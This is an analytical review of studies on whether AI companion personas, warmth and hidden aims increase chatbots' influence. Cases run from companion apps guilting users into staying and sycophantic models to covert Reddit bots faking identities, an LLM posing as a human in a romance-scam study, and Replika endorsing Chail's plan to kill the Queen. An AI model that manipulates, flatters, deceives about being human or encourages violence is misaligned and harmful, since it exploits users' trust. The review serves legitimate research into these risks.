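Some companion apps use emotional appeals to keep users talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes an audit of five large companion platforms, all of which produced emotionally manipulative messages when users tried to leave. Some companions made the user feel guilty ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), and one described grabbing the user's wrist. These messages increased engagement in an experiment with members of the general public.

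This is closer to influence than sadness is, because people who had been about to leave stayed. It is also hard to explain the result without the persona, because these pleas depend on it. However, a few more minutes of chat is a small request, and the result doesn't show that a similar plea would persuade anyone to move their savings.

De Freitas argues that such messages work through caregiving as well as attachment, because a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who seems to need help. He predicts that the tactics will work better on people who are already attached, for instance after repeated conversations or an exchange of personal details. An experiment on this prediction would directly test whether attachment adds influence, but none has yet confirmed it.

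In a study De Freitas summarises, existing Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below all their human relationships. But Replika attracts people who want a companion, so the comparison can't separate the persona's effect from differences between the users.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. The AI companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their AI relationships online, so we can't infer from the study how common this behaviour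 is or how often it works.

### When warmth changes the content

The added effect of a persona, A, rests on the assumption that both versions say the same things. But training a model to be warm may change what it says. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this on five models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the preprint of a study that *Nature* published in April 2026. They rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to make them warmer while keeping the content, trained the models on the rewritten conversations, and then gave them questions with known answers.

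The warm models' error rates were higher than the original models' by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The gap grew to 11 points when the user's question included a mistaken belief, and to about 12 when the user also expressed an emotion. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so the training had not simply made the models less capable overall. Two of the models were also trained to be cold instead, and these versions did about as well as the originals or better. Written instructions to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

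So the total difference between a warm product and a plain one has two parts:

total difference = A + effect of the changed content.

An experiment with fixed messages measures only A. If the woman writes that she has had a terrible week and is sure the fund is safe, a Mia trained for warmth may be more likely to agree than the plain assistant, even when nobody is paying a commission. Even if Mia's warm manner adds no influence, the woman could still lose money because of the training that produced it.

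The trial by Kirk and colleagues has the same complication. Their vector made the model much more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users more readily whether or not they were right. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, so the gap there was presumably smaller, but participants may have become attached partly because the model kept agreeing with them.

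Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, *Science*, March 2026). In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more certain that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again. Delivering the same content in a more neutral tone made no difference, which suggests that the effects came from the model's agreement rather than its friendliness.

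Sycophancy may also have effects that build up over time. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 participants, one lasting three weeks. They conclude that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships. If users turn to friends less often as a result, fewer people can warn them about a bad investment fund.

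Sycophancy is of limited use to a hostile system, though, because a model that agrees with its user follows the user's opinion. It would help sell the fund if the woman were already tempted. If she had doubts, the operator would need Mia to contradict her and stay her friend, and training for warmth seems to make a model worse at contradicting people.

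## Experiments and field cases in which the AI or its operator had a hidden aim

In most experiments, the chatbot has argued openly for one side or had nothing to gain. The woman with the savings, by contrast, doesn't know about the commission. Two large experiments from 2026 gave a chatbot a hidden aim, but neither chatbot had a marked persona. A covert experiment on Reddit and a week-long study of romance scams used developed characters, but they claimed to be human.

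### Plain assistants with a concealed aim

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Three of them resemble the savings example. Participants believed they were testing an AI investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, and then divided the sum again. The researchers had secretly told the model which fund to promote. In one version they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A control group read a set of cards that favoured one fund.

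The other six experiments used the same design for public policies and for food supplements. The table shows how many people who started on the other side switched to the promoted one.

| Topic | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden aim | Chatbot with a hidden aim and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

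With the funds, the switching rate was 27 percentage points higher for a plain chatbot than for the cards, even though the chatbot wasn't told to manipulate anyone. A persona would have to raise the rate to 89% to double this gain, so there isn't much room for a large R in this task.

The chatbot had a smaller effect when real money was at stake. Participants could invest a bonus of about £1 in the portfolio they had just chosen, and they believed they might lose part of it. About 52% of the card readers invested some of the bonus, compared with 60% and 62% in the two groups that had talked to the chatbot. Investing the bonus is also a loose measure of obedience, because the money went into whatever mix of funds the participant had chosen. The chatbot had no detectable effect on whether people wanted to discuss their portfolio with a professional adviser, which is the step most likely to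 save the woman from a bad fund.

The finance cards were a weak comparison. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted fund, only 17% of those who read the cards moved much further towards it, compared with 47% for the policy cards and 58% for the supplement cards. A conversation also delivers more information than six short cards.

Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, whether the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. The fund adviser averaged 3.8, with or without the manipulative tactics. Many people therefore believed that a chatbot secretly promoting a fund was on their side, even though it had not befriended them. Its role as an adviser may have been enough. This weakens one of the main reasons to expect Mia to do better, since a persona can add little trust in an adviser's intentions if people already assume they are good.

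The supplement results fit the sceptic's view in another way, because the chatbot had the least influence on the topic where its conversation was poorest. Participants found it repetitive on supplements and rated its knowledge at about 3 out of 5, compared with more than 4 on the other two topics. On supplements, the version without manipulative tactics did no better than the cards. The researchers suggest that the model's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to its instructions. This is only a rough pattern, since there were just three topics, each with different cards.

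*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied more personal questions. Each of the 1,035 participants chose a question they might ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

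For some participants, GPT-4o had a harmful hidden aim, such as making them depend on it, extracting personal data or selling them something. For others, the hidden aim was meant to serve their well-being. A control group talked to a version with no hidden aim. Half of the chatbots in each group received a profile of the participant, including their job, personality and moral values.

The average rating changed by 15.7 points, counting movement in either direction and including the control group. Judging by the published effect size, the net movement across everyone was only about 3 points. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high in the groups where the chatbot had a harmful aim, which is a better sign of manipulation. The first version of the paper reports average shifts of about 10 points for a harmful aim, close to zero for a benevolent one and 1.4 for the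 control group. It also reports that the profiles made no difference.

Ten points is close to the 9.4 that Hackenburg and colleagues found for chatbots that argued openly about politics. The topics differ too much for a real comparison, but the similar figures don't suggest that hiding the aim makes a chatbot much more persuasive. Neither of these experiments included a group who knew the chatbot's aim, so neither could measure the effect of concealment.

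Some of the shift may also be a reasonable response to the conversation. One of the statements was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, and talking to a sympathetic chatbot about being lonely gives someone some evidence for that, whatever the chatbot's aim. People can also agree with the statement without becoming dependent on AI. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs straight after the conversation, so it isn't clear how long the change lasted.

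### Emotional tactics

Guilt, flattery and fear work best for a speaker the user cares about, so a persona should add a great deal to an AI's influence if hidden aims succeed mainly through these tactics. In the evidence from plain chatbots, however, the tactics play a smaller part.

In the DeepMind experiments, telling the AI to manipulate people raised the share of replies with manipulative content from 8.8% to 30.3% (measured only for public policy). The instruction had no detectable effect on how many people switched sides on policies or funds. It did make the AI more persuasive about supplements, and it made people more likely to strengthen their preference for a fund they already favoured (49% against 42%). Shen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) on financial and emotional decisions, in which an AI given only a covert aim was nearly as effective as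 one also given explicit psychological strategies.

Shen and colleagues can't test the same comparison directly, because every chatbot with a hidden aim was also instructed to use randomly chosen tactics, ranging from guilt and flattery to mentioning experts. Instead, they ran several existing tests for manipulative or dishonest language on the conversations and checked whether the scores predicted how far people's beliefs moved. The scores for deception, manipulation and unethical strategies had correlations close to zero with belief change. Only a general rating of the chatbot's persuasiveness had a detectable correlation, and it was small (0.14). A model did all of this scoring, so the result may partly reflect how poorly it detects manipulation.

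In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their minds when the chatbot appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt when a conversation was already going badly. It also had no relationship with the participants that could make them feel guilty, so someone attached to Mia might react quite differently to the same appeal.

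### Invented people on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people present an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The bots posted 1,783 comments and supported their arguments with false identities and personal stories, according to the technology news site The Decoder. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

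The most successful version of the bots adapted its arguments to the characteristics of the person it was answering and had a success rate of 18%. Users of the forum did not notice the bots. Such results rarely come from outside a survey, and these users had chosen to discuss the subject and had no reason to please a researcher.

But they had come to the forum to hear the best case against their opinion, so the 18% rate is weak evidence of how people who haven't asked for an argument would respond. The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 they had answered. If people who had changed their minds were more or less likely to delete a post, the rate would be wrong. Nobody can check this properly because the researchers decided not to publish the results.

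The researchers varied how the model tailored or styled its arguments, but they did not randomly assign some comments to have an invented identity and others to have none. The results therefore show that fluent arguments, some backed by false life stories, can change minds on a public forum, but not how many of those minds would have changed without the stories.

Even with such a comparison, the added effect would be hard to define. A claim to be a trauma counsellor works as evidence, because readers assume that a counsellor has seen many cases. Removing the identity would remove part of the argument, as with the beluga in the sustainability experiment. These identities also made comments seem to come from people with experience and authority, but a forum user who read one comment had little time to build rapport with its supposed author and no time to become attached.

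The main ethical objection was that nobody on the forum had consented to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but had given the principal investigator a warning. The forum's moderators particularly objected to the personalisation, which broke the forum's rules as well as ethical standards. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* adds that the ethics board had at first approved arguments based on values, but the study soon went beyond these.

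Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The university promised a stricter review process that would involve online communities before any such study. The invented survivor is perhaps the clearest case of a harm that doesn't depend on persuasion. Someone who answered with their own experience of assault would have confided in a machine under false pretences, even if they never changed their mind.

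### A week with an invented friend

Romance scams depend on a persona more than any other kind of misuse. A scammer poses as a friend or lover for weeks or months, then steers the victim towards a fraudulent investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* reports interviews with 145 people who had worked in scam compounds, most of them trafficking victims forced to take part. All 34 who were interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for instance to translate messages or draft replies. None reported that AI ran a whole scam alone, and experienced people still handled the final step of taking the victim's money.

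The researchers then tested whether a language model could do the trust-building part. Their 22 participants, mostly from a university community, exchanged text messages with two partners every day for a week. They thought both partners were people, but one was a language model posing as a person. The human partners had six hours of training and were not real scammers. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

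Participants trusted the model more than the human overall (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust. The gap in perceived reliability was smaller and could be due to chance. About 46% (roughly ten people) installed the app for the model, and 18% (roughly four) did so for the human.

Every participant had both partners, so the strength of this result depends on how many people complied with only one of them. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the model, six people complied only with the model and none only with the human. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the four complied only with the human, the figure rises to 7%. The model also recommended a different app from the human, a productivity app rather than a puzzle game, so some participants may have wanted one app more than the other. As the researchers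 acknowledge, installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

The experiment had no condition without a persona. The model and the human partners had similar invented lives and followed the same general plan for building trust, so the persona was roughly constant. The model's advantage must therefore have come from something other than the persona, possibly the app. Participants praised the model as a good listener and sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. It could answer throughout the day and restart a lapsed conversation, whereas the human partners had to fit the task into their working hours. This partly supports the sceptic, because it suggests that a better conversationalist gets more out of the same character. But both the model and the human partners might have failed without the character.

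The way criminals assign their staff is indirect evidence that befriending targets makes scams more effective. In one scam compound with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding targets and building trust, and the other 13% included managers, technicians and the people who extracted the money. An organisation that cares only about profit would presumably skip weeks of friendship if a well-argued investment pitch worked as well.

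However, a scammer begins as a stranger who has texted the wrong number. Friendship gives the victim a reason to keep talking and some grounds for trust, and users of a popular AI assistant already have both. The long conversations also let scammers find out who is rich, lonely and unsuspicious, and drop everyone else. A persona may therefore be close to essential for a stranger, but it adds much less to an assistant that millions of people already consult about money.

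### A false human and an openly artificial friend

Mia would be deceptive only about her aim. The Reddit bots and the partner in the romance study also pretended to be human, which can give them influence that an openly artificial friend doesn't have. A supposed human can offer the hope of meeting, marriage or a shared future, and can claim personal experience as evidence. They may also avoid some of the wariness and distance that the AI label produced in the experiments by Ballot and colleagues and by Kleinert and colleagues. Results from an AI posing as human therefore probably overstate what a companion like Mia could do in the same amount of time.

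But a false identity can be exposed. Some participants in the romance study suspected their partner was an AI, usually because it seemed to know so much, though a simple denial generally reassured them. (Three commercial models that the researchers told to pose as human denied being an AI every time they were asked directly.) Once participants learned that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one, so there had been clues. A scammer has to keep the victim from putting such clues together until the money arrives. Mia can stay with the same person for years because she has no false identity to protect. Her user has always known she is an AI, so only discovering the commission could end the friendship.

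The two kinds of deception also suit different threats. Criminals who approach strangers have an obvious reason to pass an AI off as a human. But users would usually know they were talking to an AI if it were a misaligned assistant in an ordinary product, or a companion whose operator had turned it against them. The success of AIs that pose as humans is therefore weak evidence about those cases.

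None of these studies compared an openly artificial friend with a hidden aim, as in the savings example, to a plain assistant with the same aim. The AIs that people knew were AIs had no marked persona, and the ones with developed characters claimed to be human.

Existing methods could fill much of this gap. Researchers could run a four-week trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues, then give participants DeepMind's fund task, with the warm and plain versions promoting the same fund with the same arguments. If the plain version again persuaded 62% of those who had preferred the other fund, about 340 such people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 72% with the warm version. Fewer than half of participants start out preferring the other fund, so each group would need nearly 800 people. The two groups together would still be smaller than the trial by Kirk and colleagues,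 which began with 2,028 people.

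## Trust in and obedience to robots

Robot experiments have measured actions more often than chatbot experiments, most of which measure opinions or choices with little at stake for the participant. People have followed a robot during a fire alarm, let one into a locked building and pressed buttons they thought gave someone electric shocks. Some of these robots hardly resembled a person, so a humanlike persona can't explain why people obeyed them. When researchers have varied how humanlike a robot is, it has usually made little difference to obedience.

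### Following a robot that has just failed

Overtrust means relying on a machine more than its performance warrants. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested for it with a staged fire. Each of 26 participants first followed a robot to a room. For half of them, the robot led them badly, for instance by taking a roundabout route. The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot pointed the way out, although participants already knew a simpler route.

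All 26 participants followed the robot, including everyone who had just seen it go wrong. With so few people, the true rate could still be as low as 87%. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still didn't leave the way they had come in. Some later accounts say most of them followed the robot into the dark room, but the paper doesn't claim that.

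The robot was a wheeled machine with a lit sign that read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT", and several participants said the sign made it seem legitimate. A sign on the wall might have worked as well, but no group in the experiment saw one. The result shows that people can overtrust a machine with almost no persona. Everyone obeyed this robot, so a friendlier one could not have increased obedience.

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested obedience to a robot outside an emergency. Participants met a home-companion robot that either worked properly or made mistakes. It then made odd requests, such as to throw away private letters or pour orange juice into a flower pot. People who had seen the mistakes rated the robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as likely to do what it asked. They were less willing to do things they couldn't undo.

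Many chatbot studies rely on questionnaires, which may not show whether people will comply. If reported trust can fall without changing compliance, a persona that raises reported trust may also leave compliance unchanged. The result about irreversible requests is mildly encouraging for the woman with the savings, provided she realises that the money will be hard to get back.

### Letting a robot into a building

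In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They placed a robot at the locked doors of two student residences at Harvard, where signs told residents not to let strangers in. As people approached, the robot said, "Hello! Would you let me in?" It was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled platform with no face or arms. A hidden operator drove it and chose its replies from a few stock phrases. It spoke in a synthetic voice and gave a name if asked. The study covered 108 people in 72 encounters.

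| What the robot did | People on their own who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to leave the building | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Asked to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Asked to enter while delivering cookies | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

For the deliveries, the researchers kept the robot's body, voice and name the same but presented it as a courier, with a box of cookies, the logo of an invented company called Robot Grub and the line "I am making a delivery." This raised the entry rate among people on their own by 57 percentage points (margin of error about 26 points). People who met the plain robot often said that they couldn't tell what it was there to do, whereas almost everyone who met the courier said that it was delivering cookies.

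In 15 of the encounters, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those people helped it anyway. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger. The interview questions may have exaggerated the pattern, though, because the researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they'd had, which invites an answer about bombs, but asked people who had refused only why they hadn't let the robot through. Even so, the 13 encounters show that noticing a risk doesn't always stop people from complying.

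*Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate* (Wolfert, Deschuyteneer et al., 2020) reports a similar test by researchers at Ghent University, working with the security company Kaspersky. They used Pepper, a much more humanlike robot with a head, arms and large eyes, though it moves on wheels. The robot waited at a secured door in an office building whose staff had strict instructions not to let anyone in. Of 20 people, eight let it through, eight ignored it and four challenged it. When Pepper came back at lunchtime with a pizza, it got in on all of its roughly a dozen attempts.

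When neither robot had a delivery to make, people on their own let Pepper in about twice as often as the TurtleBot (40% against 19%). The samples were so small that this gap could easily be chance, and the buildings and people also differed. Giving the robot a delivery to make had a much larger effect in both places. Pepper's delivery, a pizza, also kept its hands full, which gave staff an ordinary reason to hold the door.

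Neither team had a person make the same request. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report from around 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. People may be generally prone to letting strangers through secure doors, whether the stranger is a robot or a person.

The Ghent researchers also had Pepper chat with five people and try to draw out personal details that could help someone reset a password. It obtained about one detail a minute. In one conversation, Pepper said that it would love to cycle but had no legs, and the talk then moved to the person's first car, age and birthplace. An operator was speaking through the robot in an altered voice, so this was a test of a human conversationalist with a robot's body. In a third test, Pepper gave four people a list of office chores. All four plugged an unknown USB stick into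 a laptop, and three opened a sealed envelope and showed Pepper the contents.

Kaspersky's *Social exposure* (2019) concluded that robots can "effectively extract sensitive information", but five conversations are weak evidence for that. Tony Belpaeme, one of the Ghent researchers, told the technology news site Verdict that more humanlike robots generally have more power to persuade. He was describing the wider literature. His own team used only one robot, Pepper, so their results can't support the claim.

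### Robots in the experimenter's role

In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, a scientist told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake. Many participants obeyed despite being plainly distressed. Researchers who study obedience to robots also have an authority press people to continue when they want to stop, but they mostly use boring tasks instead of shocks.

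Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, had people rename computer files by hand, first 10, then 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and finally 5,000. Participants didn't know how many batches there would be. For up to 80 minutes, the experimenter urged them on with prompts modelled on Milgram's whenever they seemed reluctant. The experimenter was a person in a lab coat for some participants and Nao, a small humanoid robot, for others. Of the participants instructed by the person, 86% obeyed to the end, compared with 46% of those instructed by Nao. Young and Cormier (2014) explain in *Can robots be managers, too?* that participants knew they could leave and didn't have to stay to be paid.

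*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) extended this work to machines that look nothing like a person, including a disc-shaped robot like an automatic vacuum cleaner and a computer server with lights and sounds. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) repeated the file-renaming task in Poland with Pepper.

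The closest copy of Milgram's experiment is *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023). Either a professor or a robot told participants to press ten buttons in turn, each of which supposedly gave a stronger shock to someone in the next room. For ethical reasons, the procedure stopped at 150 volts, far below Milgram's maximum. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that two of the 20 people in each group refused to continue, all between the seventh and ninth buttons.

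| Study | Task | Authority | Obeyed the machine | Obeyed a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues | Renaming files | Small humanoid robot | 46% | 86% |
| Geiskkovitch and colleagues | Renaming files | Disc-shaped robot | 38% | 86% |
| Geiskkovitch and colleagues | Renaming files | Computer server | 50% | 86% |
| Maj and colleagues | Renaming files | Larger humanoid robot | 63% | 75% |
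| Grzyb and colleagues | Giving "shocks" | Humanoid robot | 90% | 90% |

The 86% in the first three rows seems to come from a single group of people, because the 2016 article repeats the earlier figures for the human and for Nao. The evidence that people obey humans more than robots is therefore weaker than the table might suggest. The Polish experiment also suggests that people obey humans more, and its participants obeyed the robot less wholeheartedly. They renamed an average of 224 files for Pepper and 355 for the human, according to SWPS University, where the researchers work.

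The equal rates in the shock experiment don't show that a robot has as much authority as a professor. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 points, and with both rates at 90%, there was little room for either to be higher. Some participants may also not have believed the shocks were real. Grzyb and colleagues did not test the same orders from a loudspeaker or in a line of text, so the 90% rate can't be attributed to the robot's humanoid form.

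### What human-likeness adds

The file-renaming results give a rough estimate of A, the added effect of a humanlike design. Obedience was 46% with the humanoid robot and averaged 44% with the disc and the server, so A is about 2 percentage points and R is about 1.05. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no effect of the machine's body, and suggest that its perceived authority matters more. But their samples were small. One of the experiments had 32 participants, and even if they had been split into two equal groups, the margin of error would have been about 34 points, so the results rule out only a very large A.

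In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring and colleagues (2021) varied human-likeness in a different dull task, searching blurry radar images for hostile targets. A human or robot coach encouraged people to continue after they wanted to stop. Civilians went on for an average of 21.5 minutes for the human coach and less than 10 minutes for the robots. Military cadets, who might be expected to follow orders, went on for 27.6 minutes for the human and roughly 8 to 11 minutes for the robots. In an earlier report, Haring and colleagues (2019) gave figures of 9.7 minutes for a more humanlike robot and 11.4 for a less humanlike one, so human-likeness did not increase obedience there.

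In the radar task and the Canadian file-renaming experiments, people obeyed a real person about two or three times as much as a robot, but they obeyed a humanoid robot no more than a disc-shaped one. Perhaps people obey a person partly because a person can be disappointed in them or think them lazy. If so, a more humanlike body won't make a robot much more influential, but a companion might have some of a person's influence if its user believes it has feelings. None of the robots in these experiments had spent weeks giving people the impression that it had feelings.

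In an experiment with higher stakes, people trusted the most humanlike virtual robot modestly more than the least humanlike one. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) asked people to judge whether images showed enemy fighters or civilians, then decide in a simulation whether to attack. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. Every version of the robot, including the least humanlike, led people to reverse most of the judgements it disputed, which made their decisions much less accurate. Since no version could change more than 100% of those judgements, the ratio R must be below 2.

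Human-likeness may matter more for how people divide work and blame. *Whose Job Is It Anyway*, one of the first experiments on robot co-workers, varied how humanlike a robot looked and whether it was a subordinate, a peer or a supervisor. People took more responsibility for the task when the robot looked like a machine. In the savings example, a user who hands responsibility to Mia may check the fund less carefully, even if she finds Mia's arguments no stronger. Booth and colleagues also cite an experiment by Waytz and colleagues (2014), in which people expected a self-driving car to perform more competently when it had more humanlike features.

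*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants and found that human-likeness had a medium-sized positive effect on how people responded to robots. Most of the studies measured perceptions, though, and the analysis found no benefit for task performance. The effect depended heavily on the setting and was most consistent where the robot's job was social. Mia's job as a companion is social, so the average over all robots may understate the effect of her human-likeness. But if people can comply with a robot they have rated as untrustworthy, as they did in the experiment by Salem and colleagues, then a medium-sized effect on perceptions is weak evidence about obedience.

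A humanlike robot can also lose influence by acting like a boss. Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had a humanoid robot try to change people's answers in attention and memory tasks, either as a peer or as an authority that controlled their rewards and penalties. The robot was more persuasive as a peer. In U of T Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, Saunderson says people tend to play along with a humanlike robot and treat it much like a person. They may therefore resent one that claims power over them.

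This seems to conflict with the suggestion by Geiskkovitch and colleagues that perceived authority increases obedience, but the two kinds of authority were different. The file-renaming robots were running the experiment, so participants had a reason to think the robots were supposed to give instructions. The robot in the memory task threatened people's money, and they could resist it by keeping their own answer. In a field study, *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot* (2018), Agrawal and Williams stationed a large two-armed robot as a guard at a building's exit. About 60% of people followed its instructions, and those who did saw it as less aggressive than those who didn't. Here too, a robot's influence does not seem to come from threatening people.

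### Obeying the people behind the robot

People who obey a robot in a laboratory may be obeying the researchers who put it there. Wolfert and colleagues say Pepper may have acted as a proxy for the experimenter's authority when it handed out the office chores. A participant in a library study can reasonably assume that no university would let a robot infect a laptop with a virus. On this view, people trusted the researchers, rather than the robot, to have made the request safe.

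IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes a similar caution from the file-renaming research, which found signs that people may shift the authority role from the robot to a person. The researchers also saw that people may interpret an unusual request as a malfunction. Both reactions assume that a human is responsible for the robot.

Trust in the experimenter would explain the equal rates in the shock experiment, since the professor and the robot both represented the same university. It doesn't explain why people kept renaming files so much longer for a person than for Nao, because the university was the same there too. The person in the lab coat must have had some authority that the small robot lacked. So trust in the experimenter probably accounts for part of the obedience to robots, but who gives the orders also matters.

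The door studies are a better test because people met the robot without meeting a researcher first. When the TurtleBot had no obvious purpose, only three of 16 people who were alone let it in. This is much lower than the rates in most laboratory studies, as the experimenter explanation would predict. However, being asked to let a robot into a residence is different from being asked to rename a file. Students at Harvard and staff in a building with a technology institute might still have guessed that the robot belonged to a research project.

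Compliance largely returned when the robot had a delivery to make. A courier has a sender, a recipient and an ordinary reason to be at the door, so its role creates some of the trust that an experimenter creates in a laboratory. The emergency robot's lit sign may have had the same effect. In all three cases, people had reason to think that somebody responsible had sent the machine to do a particular job, and they didn't need to like it or think of it as a person.

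Time pressure probably contributed to the result with the staged fire. *In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016), a press release from the university that ran the experiment, suggests that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. In the team's earlier simulations, which had no realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. But the people who poured orange juice into a flower pot were in no hurry, so people sometimes comply with a faulty robot even without time pressure.

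Novelty could explain some of the compliance too. One student let the courier in just so she could share the video on Snapchat, and many others had the robot repeat itself while they filmed. Groups often laughed and talked about how cool it was, which may be one reason they let the plain robot in much more often than people alone did. Booth and colleagues warn that this kind of overtrust may be fragile, since residents who had heard of a robot used in a break-in would probably behave differently.

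### From robots to chatbots

A chatbot has no body, which may reduce its influence for some requests, but a body is apparently not necessary for obedience. Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) found that people were more likely to follow a robot's odd instruction to throw a book into a bin when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on video. But Holbrook and colleagues found no difference between a robot in the room and one on a screen. In an experiment by Schneeberger and colleagues (2019), participants obeyed an animated character on a screen as much as a human on a video call. About 45% of participants completed all 18 of the increasingly embarrassing tasks, including the chicken dance.

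The influence of a role should carry over to chatbots fairly well, because a role needs neither a body nor a personality. If the woman's bank called its plain assistant a "savings adviser", she might assume that someone at the bank had checked its advice, much as participants assumed that the researchers had checked Pepper's instructions. Her assumption could be wrong about this assistant even if it is right about most.

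The influence of a robot's role complicates both the sceptic's position and the case against personas. The courier robot had only a handful of stock phrases, yet people let it through a locked door more than three times out of four. So conversational fluency can't explain nearly all of a machine's influence in every setting. People seem to need very little conversation before granting a small practical request if the machine's purpose looks legitimate. Fluency presumably matters more for an investment decision, which calls for more explanation.

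The effects of novelty and group behaviour are less likely to apply to chatbots, because most people now find chatbots ordinary and usually talk to them alone, which is the situation in which the plain TurtleBot did worst. People also had far less to lose by agreeing to the robots' requests, such as holding a door or renaming files for an hour or so, than they would by making a bad investment.

Participants in these experiments had also never met the robot before it instructed them, or had met it only minutes earlier. To find out what longer acquaintance adds, researchers could compare how people respond to the same odd requests from a robot they have lived with for several months and from a newly delivered one. The robots would have to make the requests at home, with no experimenter in the room, and the control group would need a machine that does the same chores but has no name or character.

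## Chatbot personas in cases of violence and self-harm

People in the robot experiments risked little by complying. In the seven cases below, people died, nearly died or set out to kill someone after weeks or months of talking with a chatbot, which some thought of as a partner. No experiment could ethically combine such long acquaintance with such high stakes. But none of the cases includes a plain system for comparison, and only one has court findings about what happened.

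### Jaswant Singh Chail and "Sarai"

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, entered the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded weapon and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking with Sarai, a companion he had created on the Replika app. He pleaded guilty to three offences and received a nine-year sentence, which began in a secure hospital.

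According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), Chail said that he formed the plan early in 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. He applied for military and police jobs that might bring him closer to the royal family. He bought the weapon on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December, 23 days before the attempt. Sarai, his Replika chatbot, therefore can't have given him the idea, though it may have helped him persist.

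On 5 December he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether she still loved him. A week later he asked if she thought he was mad or delusional, and she said she didn't. When he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, she replied "That's very wise" and told him he could do it, according to LBC's *Star Wars fanatic with AI girlfriend given nine-year sentence*. On 22 December he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and she told him that would be all right.

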